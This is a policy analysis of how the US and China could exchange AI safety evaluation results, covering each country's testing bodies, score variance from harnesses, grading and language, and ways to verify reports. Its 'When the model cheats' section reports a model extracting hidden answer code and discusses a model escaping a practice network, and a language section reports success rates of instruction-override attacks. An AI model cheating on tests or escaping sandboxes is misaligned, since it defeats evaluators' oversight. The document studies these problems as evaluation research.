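Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating with a rival and assess how far each applies to work on evaluation. They don't assess exchanging summary results, but their reasoning extends to it fairly easily.

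| Risk | Their assessment of evaluation work | What follows for reciprocal testing |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing AI capabilities everywhere | Unlikely directly, though developers may compete to beat a hard new test | Secret test items give developers less to aim at |
| Helping a rival catch up | Sensitive if partners share elicitation techniques or precise measures of dangerous abilities | A score band avoids most of this, but a full methods report does not |
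| Exposing other secrets | High for hacking, much lower for false or biased answers | The risk is greatest in the fields where a warning matters most |
| Giving a partner the chance to do harm | Limited for jointly written benchmarks, greater for joint tests | The risk nearly disappears because neither side gets access to the other's models |

The paper gives a simple example of how elicitation can help developers. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products. Despite these risks, the paper doesn't advise rivals against working together on evaluation, and suggests that common testing software would probably not carry the same risks as shared evaluation methods.

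Sheehan accepts that sharing methods can also make a rival's models more capable, and he proposes weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he argues, Americans should want even their adversaries to use it. The principle is reasonable, but nobody has a common scale for the two percentages. If the exchange looked too risky, Sheehan would have the two sides discuss only broad approaches.

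RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these techniques anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could be valuable if progress speeds up. It prefers less technical subjects, such as the thresholds at which a model becomes a serious concern. Agreeing on those thresholds would settle one part of a shared protocol. Singer offers some evidence that the gap in testing is already small. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's.

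### Facts and judgement

Researchers could settle some of these disputes. They could train one copy of a model against an evaluation and leave another copy alone to find out how much the evaluation helps a developer. They could compare published American and Chinese methods to see how much either side still has to learn. McGuire's claim that no agreement could be verified is partly technical, and engineers can test that part by building the tools Dong describes.

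Evidence is less helpful in deciding whether US pressure on China helps or hinders cooperation. Bessent said in May that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Anthropic likewise argued in a 2026 post that safety engagement was most likely to succeed if the United States defended its advantage in computing power. Paul Triolo, quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, objected that the company had not explained how such engagement would survive the diplomatic damage. Both sides could cite recent events as support. In January 2026 the United States approved limited exports of one powerful Nvidia chip while still blocking more advanced designs, and the two governments agreed to talk four months later.

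Other disagreements depend on how each side sees the rivalry. If a technique would make Chinese AI both safer and stronger, Americans who mainly fear an accident in China will want to share it, because the damage could cross borders. Those who mainly fear a Chinese attack will want to withhold it, and neither group can learn from a test score which danger is greater. Beijing has similar trouble judging American motives. The Yuyuantantian post described American proposals for control as an attempt to get China to accept an order partly defined by American companies. Jointly written rules might ease that suspicion, but officials who believe Washington's real aim is containment could distrust even fair rules.

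## What American and Chinese evaluators test today

American evaluators mostly test whether a model could help with hacking or weapons, and developers take part voluntarily. China's compulsory tests mostly cover the content of a model's answers. A few Chinese institutes test for more serious dangers, but they have no power over developers.

### The American testing center

The main American evaluator is a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, more recently, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

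The center leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks". NIST's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and do not include loss of human control. The center also checks foreign models for hidden malicious behavior, assesses the international AI competition and defends American companies against foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether an office with those duties would be frank about an American model's dangers.

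CAISI has very good access to American models. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the center since 2024, renegotiated their agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure capability directly. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

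Despite this access, neither the companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to the center, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The center also has little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's figure for 2026 is higher, about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year government loan. Transformer puts British funding at almost six times that amount. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

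CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The center still had no permanent leader in November. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would raise its funding to $20 million and make it harder to abolish, but would leave its work largely unchanged.

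In June, administration officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluation reports, and ABC News wrote in November that the center had stopped. NIST's website nonetheless lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, as well as an evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The center may have published the GLM-5.2 assessment just before the halt, or the halt may not apply to foreign models. If this pattern continues, the public will learn more from the center about Chinese models than about American ones, which is the reverse of what reciprocal testing requires.

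Washington could draw on the UK AI Security Institute, the most developed allied evaluator. It has more than three times the American center's staff, and the two have agreed to share research and testing. Like the American center, it cannot block a model, but it seems to find more vulnerabilities. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by British testers and none found by the American center. British help would probably make an American report more reliable, though Beijing would hardly see a close American ally as neutral.

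Since April 2024, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society describes these as the only classified evaluations of frontier models that any part of the U.S. government had run regularly.

### A secret threshold for hacking

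Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the intelligence agencies a much larger role in cyber testing. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model even to trusted partners. This is voluntary, because the order doesn't authorize compulsory licensing or clearance.

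The White House said on 3 August that it had finalized the voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

This secrecy is reasonable, since a public threshold could reveal what the NSA knows about attack and defense. But the secrecy also makes the benchmark almost useless for an exchange with China. If Washington reported that a model fell below the threshold, Beijing wouldn't know where the threshold was or what the model had to do to reach it.

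American experts outside the government can't check the result either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. That would help Americans trust the test, but the centers would work under the same secrecy. A shared cyber protocol would therefore have to use CAISI's unclassified tests or new ones.

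### What Beijing requires

The compulsory part of China's system dates from the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online information, runs a filing and registration system that is the main form of clearance for generative AI services. Developers of large foundation models must complete a security assessment.

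In China, "security" is broader than in the American center's mandate, though narrower in some respects. TC260, a committee within China's official standards body, wrote a technical standard for testing the output of generative AI. According to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese government-linked institutions, the tests cover bias, privacy violations and political control over what a model generates. An early draft also mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. TC260 later began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, and the first draft of the national standard omitted those risks. If the final version followed that draft, a developer could meet the standard without anyone measuring how well the model hacks or whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

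In September 2025, TC260 and China's national computer emergency response team issued a second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The framework covers loss of control and misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it grades risks by severity. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. It would give negotiators some common vocabulary, but it is not a test.

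Chinese regulation doesn't appear to require regular testing for these dangers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points to an interview with Zhang Linghan, a professor who heads a Chinese university's institute for AI governance. According to the interview, regulation of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, and does not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The interview predates the summer of 2026, so the rules may have changed since.

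### China's voluntary evaluators

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, has run AI safety tests since April 2024. It recruits companies through an industry alliance it helps lead. For the 2026 round, it invited companies to register their models, planned to test them in June and July, and promised certificates and public results. The tests cover subjects ranging from the safety of coding models to AI smartphones, and one measures how autonomously an AI system can write code.

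CAICT's earlier results suggest that a state-backed evaluator will sometimes criticize domestic products. In July 2025, it released safety ratings of 15 models that can write code, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", its mildest category. But CAICT omits model names from most of the results it reports, so a bad score does a developer little harm. Under reciprocal testing, a report to Washington would have to name the model, and it is unclear whether CAICT would be as blunt.

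CAICT's published work mostly resembles a safeguard evaluation. In one case, a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to trick it. CAICT and the company Ant Group also examined the reasoning steps that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before answering, and found content in sensitive categories in 6 percent of cases. Neither finding shows what a skilled attacker could do with a model whose safeguards are off, which is what the American center wants to know.

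Shanghai AI Lab is closer to the American approach. This government-backed laboratory has published SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that includes requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2025, the lab and Concordia AI, an organization that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers, published a framework for managing frontier risks. Jack Clark compared the results of the lab's tests for extreme risks to Anthropic's. However, the lab's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and achieve technical breakthroughs, so it has a conflict of interest much like that of the American center, which also has to promote American technology.

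China's official counterpart to the foreign safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), unveiled around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CnAISDA is a network that does no testing itself. Its members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and several members run their own evaluations. If an agreement named only CAISI and CnAISDA as counterparts, CAISI could use its own evaluators, but CnAISDA would have to ask its members for some. The choice of member also matters because the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has the Beijing Academy on its Entity List of foreign organizations subject to trade restrictions.

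The table sets out the publicly known testing in each field. "Compulsory" means that a developer must take part.

| Risk | American testers | Chinese testers | Compulsory? | Version of the model | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CAISSI, with a classified NSA benchmark | CAICT for coding models, Shanghai AI Lab for misuse | No in the US, apparently no in China | US: often unreleased, with safeguards reduced or off. China: whatever companies register with CAICT | US: some CAISSI reports, mostly on Chinese models of late. China: CAICT ratings, often without names |
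| Biological and chemical | CAISSI | Shanghai AI Lab | No in the US, apparently no in China | US: as for cyber. China: no fixed rule known | US: very little since June. China: a benchmark and a risk framework |
| Loss of human control | No explicit place in CAISSI's mandate | CAICT in small part, Shanghai AI Lab for some extreme risks | No in the US, apparently no in China | No fixed rule known in either country | Mostly frameworks and research |
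| Content | CAISSI, for foreign influence in rivals' models | CAC's registration system, CAICT | Yes in China, no in the US | China: the service a company wants to offer, probably with safeguards on | China: CAICT ratings |

### Expertise without authority

Asia Society argues that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know most about testing models can't decide what happens to those models, and the officials who can decide usually lack the skill to test them. It says a working system has to combine technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political approval, and that no agency in either country combines them all.

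The gap affected a real decision in 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISSI, then called CAISI, seems to have tested the model in question only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Washington can therefore hold back a model despite having no licensing system, but nothing requires it to base that decision on test results.

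In China, the CAC can keep a service off the market, but it specializes in information control. The ministries of public security and state security know a great deal about hacking, while CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab know how to test models. Asia Society doubts that the Chinese testers have the links to cybersecurity and biosecurity experts that classified testing would require. It also doubts that evaluators work as closely with Chinese developers as CAISI does with American ones. The foreign ministry, which represents China in many international AI talks, has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the other agencies.

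Bessent and He Lifeng led September's dialogue, but any agreement between them to exchange results would still need approval from agencies that neither of them runs. Bessent's Treasury helps develop the American hacking benchmark under the June order, but the NSA's director makes the final decision on each model. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade negotiations, and the CAC answers to a different part of the leadership.

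The White House has begun to centralize control of federal AI work. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that coordinates this work and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The administration also recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in the story ABC News carried. Supporters think this could bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry.

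Both could be right. A report with the White House's backing would be more likely to commit the American government, but Beijing would have more reason to suspect that politics had shaped it. Washington would have similar doubts about a report from the CAC, whose head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The results would probably be most credible if the technical bodies wrote and signed them and senior officials only authorized their release.

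### Where a first protocol could start

Content is the worst place to start reciprocal testing, even though it is the one field where China already requires tests. Chinese evaluators check whether a model respects political limits on speech, while CAISI looks for foreign influence in Chinese models. CAISI could therefore treat an answer about Taiwan that passes the Chinese test as evidence of foreign influence.

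Loss of control matters a great deal to both countries, as Xi's public remarks and the American companies' own incidents suggest, but the two countries have too little testing in common to build on. At the White House in September, American developers agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether their systems work as intended. The agreement is voluntary and gives CAISI no new duty to test. In China, one of CAICT's tests apparently looks for "appeals for rights" in a model's answers, which is very different from measuring whether the model would evade its operators. Evaluators should compare methods in this field before they try to exchange scores.

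Cybersecurity has more testers in both countries and is probably the more urgent subject. But the NSA's benchmark is secret, and CAICT's coding tests don't measure how well a model breaks into networks. Asia Society says Chinese hacking of American infrastructure also makes cybersecurity especially sensitive to discuss. A protocol that uses unclassified practice networks is still feasible if both sides accept that the results would leave out what their intelligence agencies know.

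Biological and chemical misuse is the better starting point. CAISI has an unclassified mandate to test for it, Shanghai AI Lab has a benchmark that covers it, and both governments call it a danger in official documents. Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants a third party to acquire them. To avoid exchanging hazardous test items, the two sides could begin with harmless substitute tasks, such as diagnosing a failed experiment on an ordinary laboratory microbe.

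CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab would first have to agree on whether to test models with or without their safeguards. Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench measures whether a model will help with a dangerous request, while CAISI often tests what a model can do once its safeguards are removed. Shanghai AI Lab could fairly easily test open-weight models this way, but for closed ones it would need developers to cooperate, as American companies already do.

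## How much results differ when different testers measure the same model

Honest evaluators can give the same model quite different scores. The United States and several friendly countries have run joint tests since 2024, and the results give some idea of how much scores can differ even when testers cooperate.

### Joint tests among friendly countries

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results. One test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that are easy for the model. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples first. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight, yet the model scored 96.4 percent in the American test and only 89.9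 percent in Singapore's. It scored 94.8 percent in Britain's.

The teams shared their code and output logs and traced the discrepancy to different limits on answer length and different methods of picking the final answer out of the text. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, which means that more than 60 percent of the errors it had first counted against the model came from the test. Under reciprocal testing, neither government would give the other its code and logs, so a mistake like this could go unnoticed for years.

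The institutes also tested reading comprehension with SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States', a spread of more than nine points even though no team had made a mistake. This time the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The Americans had spent longer on theirs, which gave the model detailed instructions and had it reason step by step.

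The second exercise tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models, in ten languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the exercise's leaders. Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Japan and Australia also ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin. Most of the other participants translated prompts and graded answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation, and had no recorded right to do so. The exercise is therefore better evidence about language and grading than about whether independent testers reach the same score.

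The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, covered agents. Singapore again ran most of the tests for fraud and leaks of private information. Britain, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office ran the hacking tests, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States was not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, though the third used the American center's version of one hacking benchmark.

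The British institute (UK AISI, 2026) still lists the United States as a member of the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network's members have begun to write common guidance, including *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). An American evaluator could bring that guidance to talks with China, but Chinese evaluators did not take part in the exercises it is based on.

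### The harness can matter more than the model

The largest measured difference comes from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two scores for OpenAI's Astra model on the same games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

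The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple setup and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. An evaluator could follow a reasonable procedure and still get a score 37 points lower. Spending doesn't explain the gap, because the higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the lower-scoring one about $26,000.

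OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two features. Developers have an interest in higher benchmark scores, but they also know their models best. Reciprocal testing has an advantage here because a domestic evaluator can ask the developer for help more easily than a foreign one.

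That help would make the two countries' results harder to compare. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the company's own harness shows what a model can do with features built for it. For a dangerous ability, the score from the company's harness matters more, since a serious attacker would look for the best harness available. But if the American and Chinese evaluators each used a harness designed for their own country's model, a gap between the scores could come from either the models or the harnesses.

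Readers of a short report can easily overlook which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that news coverage, including TNW's own at launch, widely compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

### More effort sometimes helps

Astra has a setting for how much reasoning it does before it acts. In the Standard harness, its score fell from 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off to 17.5 percent at the low setting, then rose to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With OpenAI's features, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting. Testers can't assume that a little more reasoning will always raise the score, or that a setting that matters in one harness will matter in another.

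The hacking tests in the third joint exercise gave very different results. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that testers gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Doubling the budget produced almost no extra successes. One model often used up its budget repeating a plan that had already failed, and the other tended to give up early. Changing the prompts or removing individual tools had no significant effect either, partly because the models found simple ways around a missing tool.

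These models were much weaker than Astra, and Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could hold back a more capable one. They recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before testing each new model. One of their two models did much worse when the testers raised its "temperature", which controls how random its output is, while the other hardly changed. A protocol that fixed one temperature for every model would favor whichever model it suited. A better protocol would require testers to search for good settings and report how much searching they did.

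Faults in the test can also affect one model more than another. A search of the records found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or services, in 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A better model might have worked around many of these faults, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do.

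### Language and grading

American evaluators would presumably test mostly in English and Chinese evaluators mostly in Mandarin. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the second joint exercise, both models' overall safety in every language was within roughly 10 to 15 percent of their English results, but some individual tests had much larger gaps. When the Japanese team tried to trick the models with conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore earlier rules, the attempts worked on one model 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English, and on the other 33 percent of the time in Japanese and 23 percent in English.

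*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small Llama model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts when the same requests were made in five other languages, not including Chinese. A small automated classifier graded all the answers and may account for some of the difference.

Translation can change the question too. In the second exercise, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds much more innocent. Another prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate copyright, but it used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which the Canadian graders knew was out of copyright in Canada. American and Chinese evaluators would face the same problem with any test in which harm depends on national law.

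Testers often use a second model to grade the answers because people are slow and expensive. The Japanese team compared automated and human grading on 400 answers from each of the two tested models. For one model, the automated grader marked 41 answers as unacceptable and human graders marked 81. For the other, the numbers were 11 and 30. If one country used people and the other used software, they could report failure rates that differed by a factor of about two or more for the same answers.

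Even using the same automated grader might not solve the problem. In the third exercise, automated grades differed from human grades on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. The automated graders were generally more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter. A shared grader could therefore make an American model look safer than it is and a Chinese model look less safe. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

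These problems mostly affect safeguard evaluations, where someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Scores on hacking tests, where the model either gets in or it doesn't, still depend on whether testers count any success or average all attempts. On one set of 79 hacking tasks in the third exercise, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about half the tasks.

### When the model cheats

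The choice of scoring rule mattered even more in a test by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one software task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

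METR normally counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures. Under that rule, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR excluded those attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours. The interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because METR had no data left for several informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, at least 24 times the first estimate. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

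METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for models that improve AI themselves, relying on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. A pass or fail can be more stable than the score behind it if the testers have other evidence, but a government that received only the pass would have to trust the testers' judgement. OpenAI also reviewed and approved METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

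Cheating is particularly hard to score in a hacking test. A model that breaks out of a practice network and steals the answer has failed the task as written, but it has also shown that it can hack. If one country counted this as a failure and the other as a success, the same model would look less dangerous in the first country's results. The protocol could avoid this by requiring evaluators to report the number of cheated attempts separately.

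### American scores for a Chinese model

The choice of tests can greatly affect how a model compares with its rivals. In a report published on 1 May 2026, the US government's CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that it was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out two months earlier.

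The two organizations had chosen different benchmarks. CAISI included two that it considered free of leaked items. PortBench is its own secret test of rewriting software in another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2 is a restricted set of abstract puzzles. These are five of the nine benchmarks in its report, with scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Held-out items? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
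|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | No | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | No | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 46 | No score | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 32 (estimate) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

The table shows why secret test items are useful, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek V4 benefited from public items leaking into its training data. DeepSeek V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software test and 16 points behind on PortBench, the secret one. A leak could explain that difference, but DeepSeek V4's slight lead over GPT-5.4 mini was a little larger on PortBench, and a leak that helped only DeepSeek would have made it smaller. The gap with Opus 4.6 may have been wider on PortBench because that test is harder and so separates strong models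 more clearly.

To make the comparison fair, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and gave every model the same agent harness and budget rules. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that the model was running properly. As the ARC-AGI-3 results show, using the same harness makes models easier to compare but may miss what a model could do in a harness built for it. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget.

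The weighting also affects the eight-month figure. CAISI weighted five fields equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so two of the nine benchmarks carried two fifths of the weight. DeepSeek V4 did poorly on both. CAISI also had to estimate the hacking score from a subset of the tasks, and accuracy is especially important there because hacking is one of the abilities that worry both governments most.

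Results can change quickly from one model to the next. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's earlier models cost more and performed worse than American ones. But DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model CAISI considered comparable.

DeepSeek and CAISI each published a comparison that favored its own country, and neither needed to falsify a score to get that result. Under reciprocal testing, the two governments would at least have to agree first on which fields to compare and how much weight to give each.

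### Luck and secret test sets

Suppose both countries' evaluators follow the same rules, and each tests a model on 100 secret tasks drawn at random from its own large pool. The American model solves 30 percent and the Chinese model 40 percent. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.067

The 95 percent interval is ±1.96 times that, or about ±13 points. The Chinese model's true lead on these tests could therefore be anywhere from −3 to 23 points, and the gap may be due to chance. With 400 tasks each, the interval shrinks to about ±7 points, and chance alone becomes an unlikely explanation. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take nearly 700 tasks each, which is a lot when someone has to build a practice network for every task and keep it secret.

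Adding tasks reduces uncertainty in a way that repeating the same tasks cannot. In the third joint exercise, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off. Repeated attempts show how reliably a model solves the chosen tasks, but give little indication of whether the evaluator happened to pick easy ones.

Even thousands of tasks would not show whether the American pool was harder than the Chinese one. CAISI's statistical method helps explain why. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

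p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The score depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the tasks' difficulty. If the Chinese model were more capable and the Chinese tasks were harder by the same amount, the score would stay at 40 percent. CAISI can separate ability from difficulty because it runs many models on overlapping sets of tasks. Two countries that test different models on different tasks cannot put their results on a common scale unless they run a common reference model or share some tasks.

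A fairly small difference in difficulty would mislead them. If all the tasks within each set were equally hard, a set easier by 0.44 on this scale would raise the same model's score from 30 to 40 percent. That equals about 80 points on the scale CAISI publishes, where DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6 are 199 points apart. The third exercise had a far larger gap between two sets of hacking tasks. In both, models had to find a hidden string of text by exploiting flaws, but one model solved about 68 percent of the first set and 11 percent of the second. Some gap was likely because the second set was meant for professionals. Still, two secret national tests would need a much tighter specification than "find a flaw and retrieve the hidden text."

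### Which reports would still be useful

An exact score would suggest much more precision than these tests have. A 20-point band is more realistic, but a model near the edge of a band can easily be put in the wrong one. If a model's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in a band, a nine-point shift like the one between the British and American reading scores would move it into another band nearly half the time. A 37-point shift like Astra's would move it at least one band and usually two. Bands can therefore accommodate modest differences in prompting, but only if the evaluators also agree on the harness or describe it.

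A pass is fairly reliable when the model scores far below the danger threshold. OpenAI's two settings tripled Sol's score. If a better harness tripled the score of a model that had solved 10 percent of its tasks, the new score would be 30 percent, still well below a 50 percent threshold, but a model that had solved 20 percent would rise to 60 percent. The governments could add a third category, "close to the threshold", wide enough to allow for an underestimate that large.

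A minimum score would be easier to defend. Weak prompts, small budgets and broken practice networks usually lower a capability score, so "at least 30 percent" can remain true even when the testing was poor. Leaked test items or a scoring rule that counts cheating as success could still inflate the score. The recipient would learn that the model can do at least this much on the testing country's tasks, but would have no assurance that it can't do more.

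None of these reports would reliably show which country's model was more dangerous unless the gap was enormous. Changes within one country's results are easier to interpret. If Chinese evaluators used the same secret tasks, harness and scoring rule for two successive models, the unknown difficulty of the tasks would affect both scores. A rise from 20 to 60 percent would be a real warning if the tasks hadn't leaked in the meantime. If the evaluators had to change the harness for the new model, they could also run the old model in it to see how much of the rise came from the harness.

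## How each side could check the other's testing

Suppose Beijing reports that its newest model got into 20 to 40 percent of the practice networks. Washington would want to know whether the evaluator tested the model the company will release, whether it ran the agreed test, and whether it tried hard enough. A failure on any of these could make the score too low, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to the others. The table shows what each available check could establish.

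| Check | Stated model? | Stated test? | Enough effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides test a common reference model | No | Partly | Yes, but only for that model |
| The recipient repeats the test on a released model | Yes, if the weights are public | Partly, since the recipient has its own test items | Often, if the recipient tests well |
| The recipient reads some test records | Not without other evidence | Yes, if the records are genuine | Partly |
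| Observers visit | Weakly | Mostly | Partly |
| The evaluator sends a fingerprint of the model file | Only once the weights are public | No | No |
| Secure hardware signs a record of what it ran | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Attempts and spending, but not skill |
| A cryptographic proof accompanies the model's answers | Yes | Partly | No |

### Testing the testers

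In laboratory proficiency testing, an organizer sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their results. For AI, the sample would be a reference model that both countries' evaluators test under the shared protocol. An older open-weight model would work, since neither side would have to share anything secret.

The standard comparison divides the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

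E = (x₁ − x₂)/√(U₁² + U₂²)

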